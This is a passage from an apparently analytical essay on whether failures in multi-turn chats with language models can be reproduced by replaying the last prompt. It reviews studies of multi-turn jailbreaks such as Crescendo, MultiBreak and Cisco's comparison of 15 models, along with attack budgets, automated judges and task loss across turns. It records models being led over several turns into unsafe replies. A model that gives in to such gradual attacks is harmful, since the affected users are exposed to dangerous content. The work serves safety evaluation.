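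Russinovich and colleagues also restored the model's previous reply one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose with each sentence, except where a sentence drew attention to the nature of the request. The probability still climbed to 100% when they removed the most influential sentence, and removing other influential sentences gave similar results. A reviewer therefore couldn't have found one decisive sentence and kept only that.

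This result comes from one conversation with one model. The researchers also estimated compliance from the first word of the reply, comparing the probability of "Sure" with that of "I", which usually began a refusal. A reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, so the percentages are imprecise. But a rise from 17% to nearly 100% is probably too large for this imprecision to explain.

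### Later tests with dialogues

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attempts succeeded against a newer model, a hardened version of Llama 3 8B. Unseen single-turn attacks on the same model succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The two kinds of attack used different messages, so the difference in success rates doesn't isolate the effect of history.

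In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from dialogues that led a model to comply with a harmful request, then altered the earlier turns while keeping the final request fixed. Compliance fell substantially when they shuffled the turns, even though the content was the same. It also fell when they cut the history short or inserted a refusal. A refusal lowered compliance most when it came late in the dialogue or replaced the opening.

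Li and colleagues also found that the model complied less often when it saw the last two parts of the dialogue than when it saw only the last one. They suggest that the middle turns act as noise when the opening is missing. If so, a reviewer can't assume that adding back a little more history brings the replay closer to the original.

The same researchers ran their attack on Llama 3 8B without any accumulated history. The failure rate dropped by 25.5 percentage points, more than when they removed any other component. But the full attack had succeeded on 94% of requests, so the model apparently still failed on more than two-thirds of them without the history. Each message kept other parts of the attack, including its framing, so this test differs from replaying an ordinary final prompt. It still suggests that a failure found in a long dialogue doesn't necessarily depend on the dialogue.

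*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, but its evidence on this point is weaker than it first appears. The team built 10,389 scripted dialogues of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims, and tested them on five models. They report that prompts which seem benign alone become effective attacks within a dialogue. In the five categories of harm where single prompts were least effective, six-turn dialogues raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points.

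However, a separate model wrote the single prompts for the same harmful aims, so they were not the last messages of those dialogues. The result therefore shows that some aims are easier to achieve through dialogue, but not that the same message fails alone and succeeds after a conversation. Choosing the five lowest categories also inflates the gain, because some of them probably scored low partly by chance. And the researchers built the dataset from dialogues that had worked against their test models.

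The size of the effect also depends on which automated judge scores the replies. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama Guard rated 83% of first attempts as successful, while GPT-4o-mini rated 27% as successful. That 56-point difference is larger than a gain of 44.8 points.

Song and colleagues provide evidence about the role of chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, where Llama Guard agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time, 68% of the dialogues succeeded in one attempt and 94% succeeded at least once in ten. Running each dialogue once would therefore miss more than a quarter of those that succeed within ten attempts, even with every user message sent in order. The model writes new replies in each attempt, so the histories vary slightly, and repeated attempts give Llama Guard more chances to make a mistake. Even so, most of the gap is probably due to random sampling.

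Because the user messages are scripted, anyone with the dataset could send the last message of each dialogue to a fresh session. That would estimate q for thousands of adversarial dialogues, but Song and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Rewriting the record of a game

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the history much more cleanly, though they studied a milder kind of failure. They had copies of a model play repeated games against each other and measured how often the players cooperated. In their Trust Game, players earn ten points each if both cooperate and four each if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns twenty. Before each decision, the model reads the rules, the results of up to 80 past rounds, and an instruction to maximise its total long-run payoff.

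With 80 real rounds in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time. When the researchers kept the latest two rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented ones in which both players had cooperated, cooperation rose to 97.4%. Every prompt contained 80 rounds, so the change can't be due to a shorter history. The researchers tested five models, with three runs of 500 rounds in each condition.

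The table adds the cooperation rates that Liu and colleagues measured when the models saw no past rounds at all.

| Model | No history | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9% | 3.4% | 36.3% |

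The effect weakened as the researchers left more real rounds in place. Gemma's cooperation rate was 84% with two real rounds, 46% with ten and 11% with forty. In another game, the Traveler's Dilemma, they compared two invented histories, one fully cooperative and one that included defections. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after the first and 3% after the second. Both histories were artificial, so artificiality alone can't explain the difference. However, the two Llama models cooperated in practically every round after both histories.

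The jump from 6.9% to 97.4% includes feedback between players over 500 rounds. Once a player cooperates, its partner sees that in the next round and may cooperate too, so a small initial change can grow. The percentages are therefore not the chances that a single reply will be cooperative.

The no-history column matters more for replay. Llama-3.3-70B defected in 93% of rounds after 80 real rounds, and in nearly 100% with no history. A reviewer who treated defection as the failure and removed the history would reproduce it almost every time. By that comparison, the failure doesn't depend on history, even though a different history nearly eliminates it. The reviewer would confirm the reported failure but might misunderstand its cause, since the model may defect as a precaution when it has no history with its partner and in retaliation after a long record of defections.

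The history also sits inside the prompt for each round, next to the rules. Copying the whole last prompt would therefore preserve it.

Two other results limit how far the finding extends. In ten of the 28 combinations of model and game the researchers tested, cooperation stayed above 90% at every history length from two to 80 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B also cooperated in every round of the Trust Game when it gave its decision without writing out any reasoning, even with 80 past rounds in view. A reviewer who restored the full history but switched off the reasoning would have missed the failure.

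### The same claim from a different speaker

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of a claim the same and changed only who appeared to have said it. They planted a wrong claim, such as an incorrect multiplication, in a model's own reasoning. In the baseline, the claim appeared only there. In the other conditions, they added an identical copy labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. Every test ended with the same instruction to check the reasoning for mistakes.

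The experiment used nine models and three kinds of arithmetic and logic problem, in 12 combinations with 30 tasks each. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In ten of the 12 combinations, the most effective label produced a statistically significant gain of 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 93% on one set of logic puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53% to 93% on arithmetic.

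To test whether an extra copy helps simply by drawing attention to the claim, Chen and colleagues placed the copy in the model's own reasoning instead. This raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points, a difference that could be chance. Setting the claim apart with brackets or neutral tags explained some of the gain. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B identified the error 17% of the time in the baseline, 33% to 40% with brackets or neutral tags, and 70% with the memory label.

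This result measures whether the model points out the mistake. The accuracy of its final answers barely changed, and models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. But a separate test found a large effect on answers. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B wrong claims on arithmetic problems it had previously solved. It adopted about 83% of the claims when they appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% when they came from a user, a tool or memory.

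A reviewer who pastes an old conversation into one message relabels the model's replies as the user's text. If the model originally failed because it relied on its own mistake, it might be more likely to notice that mistake in the replay. The reviewer can make this less likely by sending the earlier turns with their original speaker labels, though hidden reasoning may still be missing.

The final instruction could matter just as much as the label. With the same history and the wrong claim in memory, Qwen2.5-72B's adoption rate rose from 3.3% to 70% when the researchers told it in the last message to trust the memory without checking it.

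The effect may be smaller in models trained to reason at length before answering. In the baseline, one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, already identified 77% of the errors, and no label significantly raised that figure. In a small additional check, DeepSeek-R1 identified all of the errors under every label. The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

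### How the researchers chose their cases

These experiments don't show that most reported failures depend on history, because the researchers looked for cases where history would matter, or built them. Chen and colleagues first discarded tasks on which the model corrected the planted error without being asked, and they warn that their gains don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. Russinovich and colleagues began with a conversation they knew would work.

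Suppose that 50 of 1,000 failures are stateful. A researcher searches for failures that mostly disappear without their history, finds those 50, and measures p = 0.5 and q = 0.02. If 500 were stateful instead, the same search could produce the same p and q. The results would describe stateful failures correctly in both cases, but they wouldn't show whether such failures are rare or common.

In ordinary conversations, the share could be lower than in these experiments because most users don't deliberately build a history that makes a harmful request succeed, as an attacker does. It could also be higher, because people in long conversations write short messages that mean little alone, such as "So I can just stop tonight?" None of the laboratory tests here measured how often such messages lead to failures.

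A fairly small random sample of real reports would be enough to estimate the share that are stateful. If 40 of 200 reported failures proved to be stateful, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from roughly 15% to 26%. Replaying each report ten times with its history and ten times without would take 4,000 replays, which a company could easily run for a chatbot if it had kept the histories.

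## Comparisons of single-prompt and multi-turn test scores

People who argue that single prompts miss failures often cite safety test scores. For example, a model might comply with 3% of harmful requests sent as single prompts and 25% of those that an attacker pursues through a conversation. Conversation history is only one possible reason for such a gap, because the two scores usually come from different messages and often from different numbers of attempts. These comparisons do, however, cover more commercial models than the experiments that keep the last message fixed.

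### Benchmarks with one prompt and one reply

Two of the best-known safety benchmarks, HarmBench and AILuminate, score one reply to one prompt. Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) describes HarmBench as a set of 510 harmful behaviours that testers try to obtain through single prompts only. The official test for AILuminate, which comes from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a model 12,000 private prompts per language across 12 hazard categories. MLCommons states on its website that "the current version supports only single turn conversations", and the benchmark leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists the constraints of single-turn interactions as a limitation.

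MLCommons has also drafted a jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a model's results worsen when prompts are adversarial. Its description covers text prompts and prompts with images but doesn't mention conversations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on the standard AILuminate test, and every model tested did worse on jailbreak prompts. That drop shows that adversarial wording affects results, but it doesn't show whether earlier context does.

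Researchers can also use conversations to try to elicit the behaviours in a single-prompt benchmark. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this with 159 of HarmBench's behaviours, so a score "on HarmBench" could come from single prompts or from conversations.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

A May 2026 study by Conley and Chang of Cisco is the largest comparison of single-prompt and multi-turn testing on commercial models. They tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn tests used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or roughly 97 conversations per model, and the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

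The table shows the eight models with a gap of more than 15 percentage points, along with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-prompt score.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
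| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning have almost identical single-prompt scores, yet they have the lowest and highest multi-turn scores in the study. Someone who saw only the single-prompt results would consider them equally safe.

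In the two Grok rows, turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on the same model, so a reviewer replaying a conversation would also need to restore the reasoning setting.

Conley and Chang recommend that companies publish success rates for each type of multi-turn attack with every release and document how settings such as reasoning affect safety. Companies should also hold back a release if results worsen by more than three points on the kinds of prompt and content where models are weakest, and manually review any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn scores differ by more than 15 points in either direction. None of this would help a reviewer confirm a particular report, but the 15-point rule would identify models for which single-prompt tests are a poor guide.

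Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers believe that models are unsafe in conversation. In its blog post on the study, Cisco concludes that companies need protection outside the model, such as guardrails and monitoring, and names its own product, Cisco AI Defense. It also says that a pattern from its earlier study of eight open-weight models, where multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, holds for proprietary models. The results for the three Nova models contradict this, though Cisco presents them prominently in both the report and the post.

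The study has other limits. The team chose its prompts partly because they were effective attacks, so the rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. It tested the models without the system prompts and filters a finished product would have. It also calculated the margins of error as if each attack were independent, although there were nearly five attacks per conversation, so the multi-turn margins are probably too narrow. Correcting them wouldn't affect gaps as large as Gemini's or Nova Lite's.

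### What the negative gaps mean

Across Cisco's 15 models, single-prompt scores underestimate multi-turn scores for at least ten models and greatly overestimate them for three. The error is therefore not systematic, because a systematic error has to run in one direction.

For any one model, though, the gap can still be systematic. Nova Lite's single-prompt score has a margin of error of about two points, so sending more prompts of the same kind wouldn't close a gap of 35 points. The direction of the gap depends on the model and can't be predicted from the single-prompt score, as Nova 2 Lite and Grok show. Single-prompt tests often understate multi-turn risk and sometimes greatly overstate it, so the claim that they systematically understate it is too strong.

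The negative gaps don't show that conversation makes the Nova models safer, because Cisco's single prompts and multi-turn attacks used different messages. Failures on single prompts were concentrated in a few prompt templates, the most effective of which succeeded 37.5% of the time across all the models. The Nova models may be especially weak against those templates, which would make them fail more often on single prompts regardless of how history affects them. They might also become more cautious after suspicious early messages. Cisco's data can't distinguish these explanations, and the same problem affects the positive gaps.

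### Up to 51 replies to a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed the same request through much longer conversations. They tested three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B, on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, an automated judge, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

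They count depth in messages, starting from zero, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For the shorter conversations, they generated two versions of every message and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times. For the longer conversations, they ran 2,500 per model and request.

At the first reply, 85% to 100% of responses were safe, depending on the model and request. The safe share fell to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. Gemma did worst, dropping from 85% to 15% on the medical request.

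The failure rate at depth 101 covers only the replies at that depth, whereas many multi-turn tests count a conversation as a failure if any reply in it was unsafe. Unsafe replies in the model's 50 earlier turns therefore don't count toward this rate, though an early concession may make later ones more likely.

The simulated user's messages generally became safer. After about depth 30 to 40, Llama Guard rated around half or more of them as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies continued to get worse. If the replies depended only on the latest message, they should have improved. Salmani and Lewis say this suggests that the accumulated history matters but doesn't prove it.

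A late message such as "and how much of the second one?" can look safe because the harmful part is earlier in the conversation. The researchers didn't send the late messages to a fresh session, and they have withheld the conversations to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't run this test either.

The experiment also tested only two requests, so its thousands of conversations give precise figures for those two but little evidence about others. All the results depend on one automated judge, which may be more likely to label a reply unsafe after a long adversarial conversation. Repetition, conversation length and the number of earlier model replies all increased together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the decline.

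### Final-turn scores and changes in ranking

A test can include a long conversation and still miss failures if it scores only the last reply. Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, studied three small reasoning models in 450 conversations of 15 turns each, with another model as the attacker. They judged the reasoning and the visible reply separately at every turn. They argue that a model can adopt an unsafe position early and still look, at the final turn, as safe as a well-behaved model.

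When the models were not told whether humans were watching, the visible reply was unsafe in 13% of turns for Phi-4-Reasoning-Mini, 32% for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 51% for Qwen-4B-Thinking. Kasu and colleagues give totals over all turns but don't report how many conversations failed early and ended safely, so the totals don't show how many failures a final-turn score would miss. Some failures were unsafe reasoning behind a safe reply, which an ordinary user would have no reason to report. These made up as much as 53% of DeepSeek's turns in one condition.

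The study used one scenario and one attacker. Its judges read each reply without the rest of the conversation, so they could have missed replies that were dangerous only because of what the user had asked, such as "yes, go ahead".

Reviewers have to find the turn that failed before they replay a prompt. If a model gave dangerous instructions in the sixth turn and refused in the fifteenth, replaying the last message tests the wrong part of the conversation, even with all the context restored.

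The format can also change which model looks safest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, scored 13 open-weight models on 715 single prompts and 100 four-turn conversations, all written for the test. The two rankings correlated at 0.732, where 1 means identical order. InternLM2.5-20B fell from first on single prompts to third in conversations, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth, and GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first.

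Some reordering would happen by chance with so few conversations. Wang and colleagues also point out that the two parts contain different items, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of adding turns. Their automated judge disagreed with a human on 40 of 150 cases and gave the lower score in 38 of them.

Their conversations are still useful because they resemble ordinary ones more than jailbreaks do. In one example, a teenager says they have borrowed from a classmate and secretly used family money. In their next and last message, they say that a livestream is starting again tonight and that they want to send more gifts to recover their place on the fan leaderboard. Without the earlier message, this sounds like a question about pocket money.

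### More attempts

Multi-turn testers often get several chances to obtain a harmful reply, while a single-prompt test usually allows one, and this difference can greatly affect scores. One study reported that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts when each was tried once. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts unchanged, 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them.

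The 52-point rise is nearly as large as Gemini 3 Pro's gap in the Cisco study, and it involved no conversation. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different temperatures and judges. Many of the prompts were also fairly harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

The same arithmetic could explain much of Cisco's positive gap. If a model had ten independent chances to fail, each with GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate of 2.74%, it would fail at least once 24.3% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.4's multi-turn score of 24.68%. The match is partly luck, because real attempts aren't independent and some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. It is also unclear whether each of Cisco's "attacks" was a whole attempt or one exchange within it. If it was one exchange, the multi-turn scores wouldn't be raised by having several chances to fail.

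Extra attempts can't explain the Nova results, since more attempts can only raise a success rate. They also don't explain every case where multi-turn tests had higher success rates than single prompts. Song and colleagues compared single prompts with scripted dialogues for the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt in each format, and the dialogues still succeeded more often.

MT-JailBench measures the effect of the attacker's budget. Zhang and colleagues ran five published multi-turn attacks on four models. They tested each attack first with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then with at most ten exchanges, no fresh starts and up to three retries per turn. Separately, they required three automated judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

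| Attack | Original settings | Small budget | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack appears more than three times as effective as Crescendo under the original settings, but Crescendo does better with both restrictions. The success rate ranges from 7.6% to 81.1%, even though the model and the harmful goals stay the same.

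MT-JailBench has no single-prompt test, so it doesn't measure the gap between single-prompt and multi-turn scores. If GPT-5 failed on, say, 10% of single prompts, its multi-turn failure rate would be anywhere from 2 points lower to 71 points higher, depending on the attack, budget and judges. A published gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also state these choices.

The choice of strategy seems to matter less than the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared an attacker that tried a list of different strategies with one that repeated a single strategy and relied on random variation. The repeated strategy succeeded sooner, but both reached similar success rates after enough runs. In the Cisco study, average success also differed by only about ten points between types of attack, while the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 points within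 each type.

### Adaptation, wording and judges

A multi-turn attacker can also read each reply and adjust the next message. In MT-JailBench, the method used to write the messages accounted for most of the variation in attack success. The two strongest attacks under controlled conditions, Crescendo and XTeaming, generate each message using the model's previous reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this adaptation may explain their success, but they didn't test it separately from the messages' other qualities.

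*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) turned each of 2,000 harmful requests with images into scripted dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns, and tested 17 models at temperature zero. Unsafe replies rose from 11–41% for single prompts to 42–57% for eight-turn dialogues, and every model did worse with two turns than with one. Because the dialogues were scripted, the attacker couldn't adapt to the model under test, so adaptation can't have caused the increase.

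However, Zhu and colleagues changed the wording along with the length. The dialogues used jailbreak techniques, other AI models wrote both sides of the earlier conversation, and the researchers edited out refusals. They also appear to have chosen some of the requests because three models had refused them as single prompts, which would lower the single-prompt scores. The results also varied. Some requests succeeded with two and eight turns but failed with four and six, and for satirical content, models failed less often in dialogues than on single prompts.

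The judge can create a gap as well. If a is the true failure rate, t is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as failures, then on average:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two models with the same true failure rate of 50% could have measured failure rates of 60% and 46%, even if the judge is 80% accurate on both. The same problem can arise when comparing single-prompt and multi-turn tests. In an invented example, a model fails 10% of the time in both formats, and the judge catches 90% of failures in each. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies to single prompts but 15% of safe replies in long, suspicious-looking conversations, the measured failure rates will be 10.8% and 22.5%. A judge that reads the whole conversation could plausibly make this kind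 of mistake.

### What a score gap implies for a replay

Most of these differences don't affect a reviewer who replays a user's report. The user has already found the message that worked, so the reviewer doesn't need to adapt it or search for a better one. The reviewer can also try the message equally often with and without the history, and use the same judge both times. Any part of a score gap that comes from extra attempts, adaptation or inconsistent judging is therefore not evidence of how many failures a reviewer would miss by replaying only the final prompt.

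The gap between a model's single-prompt and multi-turn failure rates doesn't show how many failures final-prompt replay would miss. Suppose a model fails on 10% of single prompts and in 10% of conversations. The gap is zero, but if every failure in conversation depends on history, replay would miss nearly all of them. Another model might fail on 3% of single prompts and in 25% of conversations because attackers in conversation eventually find wording that works just as well in a fresh session. The gap is 22 points, but replay would miss none of the failures. Likewise, Nova Lite's negative gap doesn't mean that its conversational failures would recur if only the last messages were replayed.

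Each prompt in a single-prompt benchmark also normally contains the whole harmful request, which the last message of a conversation often doesn't. A model could therefore fail less often when only the last message is replayed than its benchmark score suggests. It could also fail more often if that message is unusually effective.

A large positive gap is still a good reason not to trust a clean single-prompt result. GPT-5.4 refuses about 97% of Cisco's single prompts, so its refusal of a prompt in a fresh session is weak evidence against a report that it failed forty turns into a conversation. A reviewer would learn more by restoring the conversation.

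To estimate state loss from a multi-turn test, researchers would have to resend each message that led to an unsafe reply, once with the earlier conversation and once without it. Kasu and colleagues have released their 450 conversations to researchers under a restricted licence, and these would be enough to make the estimate for three small models.

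## Whether a conversation can be condensed into one prompt

A reporter can include the earlier context in a single prompt. The woman with epilepsy could describe her condition, her medicine and her tiredness, then ask whether she can stop taking the medicine tonight. If prompts like this usually reproduced the failure, a company that accepted only single prompts would lose few genuine reports, and its reviewers wouldn't have to restore long conversations.

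Research on jailbreaks gives this argument some support. *M2S* (2025) found that a carefully structured single prompt can keep much of the advantage a multi-turn attack gets from context. Many-shot attacks are already single prompts. Attackers can also revise a condensed version until it works, as entrants to OpenAI's biology contests have to. A user who ran into a failure by accident has less reason to do that, and probably less skill.

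### Failures caused by facts in the history

The best evidence for condensing comes from everyday conversations. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) built 195 conversations of three or four turns, most with photographs, in which something earlier makes an ordinary request risky. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board, then later shows the empty board and proposes preparing tomatoes on it for a cold side dish, without mentioning washing it.

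The researchers sent the user's messages one at a time, then sent them all in a single request, in the same order. Across 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the share of cases handled safely fell by an average of only 1.21 percentage points with the single request. It rose for seven models and fell for nine.

The chicken failure can still appear in a condensed prompt because the fact that causes it fits into one sentence. The reporter could write, "I cut raw chicken on this board earlier and it's empty now. Can I slice tomatoes on it?" A model that treats an empty board as a clean one, as the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did in the original conversation, would probably still approve. Replaying only the last message would hide the failure, as in the painkiller example.

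Average success can stay nearly the same even when different cases fail. *SpecPath* (2026) tested coding agents on different revision histories that led to the same final specification. Average success barely changed, but of 100 sets of runs in which the agent succeeded when given the specification directly, 35 included a failure on at least one of the equivalent histories. Chance accounts for some of these, since each extra history is another opportunity to fail.

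### The same task in one message or several

On tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, condensing makes a much larger difference. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions from existing benchmarks and presented each one in three ways:

1. The model received the full original instruction in one message.
2. The researchers split the instruction into pieces, each with one element of the task, and joined the reworded pieces as a bulleted list in one message. This checked whether splitting and rewording did any harm.
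3. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model replied each time.

They ran each instruction ten times in each format on 15 models, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Task | Full instruction | Pieces joined in one prompt | Pieces over several turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
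| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores on joined prompts were 95.1% of those on full instructions, so splitting the text lowered scores only slightly. Revealing the pieces over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% in relative terms, where GPT-4.1's fall from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries counts as 51%. Scores fell this much even though the scoring favoured the conversations by giving the model credit for its best answer at any turn.

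A reporter who condenses a conversation into a list of requirements replaces the multi-turn version of the task (last column) with the joined version (middle column). On database queries, GPT-4.1 failed 54% of the time when the requirements were spread over turns and 13.5% when they were joined. The failures on joined prompts are probably concentrated in a few hard tasks, so many of the tasks that failed in conversation would pass nearly every time once condensed.

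Laban and colleagues also asked whether the models became less able or less reliable. For each instruction, they took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as the model's aptitude, which is roughly how well it does on a good run. Unreliability was the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P90(scores)
U = P90(scores) − P10(scores)

When models received the task through a conversation instead of one full instruction, their aptitude fell by about 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 in good runs and from 68 to 24 in bad runs. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation went.

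Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the conversations repeatable, because small differences in early replies grew as the conversation continued. A reviewer who resends the user's messages and lets the model write new replies therefore starts a different conversation, in which the failure may not occur. The reviewer also needs the recorded replies to restore the original context.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

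Newer models have narrowed the gap, mostly on code. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team retested the latest models. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the six tasks on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. The gap between the full instruction and the conversation was 19.3 points for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 13.7 points for the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

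In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks, scored only the final answer, and found a larger gap. Eight models averaged 91.7% when they received the task in one message and 55.4% when they received it over several turns. That average includes small, older models such as Llama 3.1 8B, but current models also did badly outside code. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 97% to 88% on code and from 94% to 42% on database queries.

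Five of the eight models, from four developers, scored between 42% and 43% on the database conversations. Such similar scores suggest that part of the drop comes from the test, perhaps because some requests become ambiguous when they are split.

Researchers also disagree about whether the simulated users are realistic. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumptions, as many real users would. Laban expects losses with real users to be worse, because people change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the accuracy of GPT 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5 on maths problems fell steadily as the user made more changes, which supports his view.

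The gap between how models perform in conversation and how they perform when given everything at once may not last. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to match their single-prompt answers in conversation, and concluded that the loss from incomplete instructions is "largely closeable". For the dispute over replay, the effect of rewriting matters more than how realistic the users are. *Intent Mismatch* recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting the model's input to make the user's intent clear. A careful reporter who condenses a conversation does nearly the same thing, and so may remove the failure they are trying to report.

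### Failures caused by the model's earlier answers

Laban and colleagues found that models often answer before they have all the information, guess the missing details, and then rely too heavily on those first answers. One of their maths problems shows how this could happen. A user wants to know how much profit a friend made on a house. The friend bought it for $80,000, and its value rose by 150%. Suppose the model replies that the house is worth $200,000 and the profit is $120,000. The user then mentions that the friend spent $50,000 on repairs, which makes the correct profit $70,000, but the model repeats its earlier figure.

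If the user condenses the conversation into one prompt to report the error, the model reads all three numbers before it calculates anything. It has no earlier answer to rely on, so it will probably get $70,000. The reviewer then sees a correct answer to what looks like the same question.

Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that told the model its earlier answers were wrong and restated every requirement. Scores improved but stayed below those for single prompts. The last message contained the whole task, so the remaining loss probably came from the earlier conversation. A model can therefore fail on a complete last message in the original conversation but succeed when the same message is replayed in a fresh session.

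To test the effect of earlier answers, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and generated a new final answer. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures.

Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the model was generating them again. To check this, the researchers also regenerated the final answer with the history unchanged in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing the earlier replies raised the average score by 0.36 more than regenerating alone did. The earlier replies therefore caused many of the failures, at least in that model. On code, however, removing the earlier replies made results worse on average, presumably because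 they contained useful drafts.

The researchers tried replacing each reply, one at a time, in 157 selected failures. In 76 of them, at least one replacement led to a correct final answer, though testing every reply gave the researchers several chances per conversation. Someone reporting a failure who tidies the transcript by cutting one unhelpful reply could remove the cause of the failure.

### Details that a summary leaves out

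People who summarise a conversation naturally drop anything the user took back. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The user suggests changing four bags to two, then tells the model to ignore the change. The correct cost is $300, but a model that uses the rejected number will answer $150. A sensible summary would mention only the four bags and so omit the likely cause of the mistake.

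Chen and colleagues tested such tasks with and without the rejected suggestion, both in one message and over several turns. The table gives the average accuracy of their eight models.

| Format | No suggestion | Suggestion made and rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
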